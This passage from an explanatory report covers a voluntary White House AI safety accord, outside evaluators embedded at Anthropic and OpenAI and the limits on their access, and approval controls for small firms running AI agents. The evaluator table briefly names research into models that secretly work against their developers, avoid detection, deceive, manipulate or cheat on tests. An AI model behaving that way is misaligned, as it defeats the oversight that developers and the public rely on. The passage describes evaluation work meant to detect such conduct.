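Outside evaluation is a form of separation of duties for an AI company, because someone other than the developer judges whether a model is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

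The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing". Kumari's *US AI accord* says that the accord isn't a law and sets no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

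Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses controls it helped to design. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

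Anthropic gives METR more access than it gives other outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

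METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which may be true. METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

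Accenture, a consulting firm, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects in detail. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four with the September promise.

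| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
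| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of employee-level access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to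 deepen the arrangement.

Lack of time also limits outside investigations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

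The developers still choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators may examine and redact parts of the report. The evaluators' right to describe these limits publicly is a real gain, because people will be able to see when a company hides too much. But no law obliges either company to continue if the findings become embarrassing. The evaluations also cover only the accord's third layer, and they do not show that a signatory has set up the board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The courts may exert stronger pressure, since California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

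### Small teams and thin responsibility

All these limits take time, and a shop with three employees can't assign eight control points to different people. If the only person who understands the agents needs a signature from someone who doesn't, the signature mostly adds delay. A team that has to wait two days to correct a bad instruction may leave it in place, or make the correction somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

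Adding approvers can weaken the check. Suppose one careful approver catches half of the bad changes. The company adds two more, and each of the three now assumes that the others have read the text and catches only 15%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, which is less than the one approver caught alone. Two people per change are usually enough if each is responsible for a different question. At the retailer, the author is responsible for whether the change works, and the legal department for whether it matches the published policy.

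A company can manage with fewer controls if its exposure is low. Exposure is the most money one person could release in a day multiplied by the number of days before anyone else would notice. If a small shop pays refunds from a separate account that never holds more than €2,000, its exposure is €2,000 however long the owner is away. The shop can reasonably let one person write and approve the instructions, but it should still have keys that expire, a bank alert on the owner's phone, and an outside accountant who reads the log once a month.

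Larger companies can also use lighter controls for some agents. In IMDA's case study, the drug company MSD sends agents with little independence through a quick approval process and reserves its full technical review for those with the most. If an agent only drafts replies for staff to edit, a finance controller doesn't need to approve each change to its instructions. Once the company lets that agent send the replies itself, a second person should approve those changes.

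A few cases need more than the lighter controls, even in a team of three. If one person could empty the main bank account, delete the only copy of the customer records or expose medical files, the team should ask its bank, accountant or hosting company to act as a second approver. If nobody suitable agrees, the agent shouldn't have that power.
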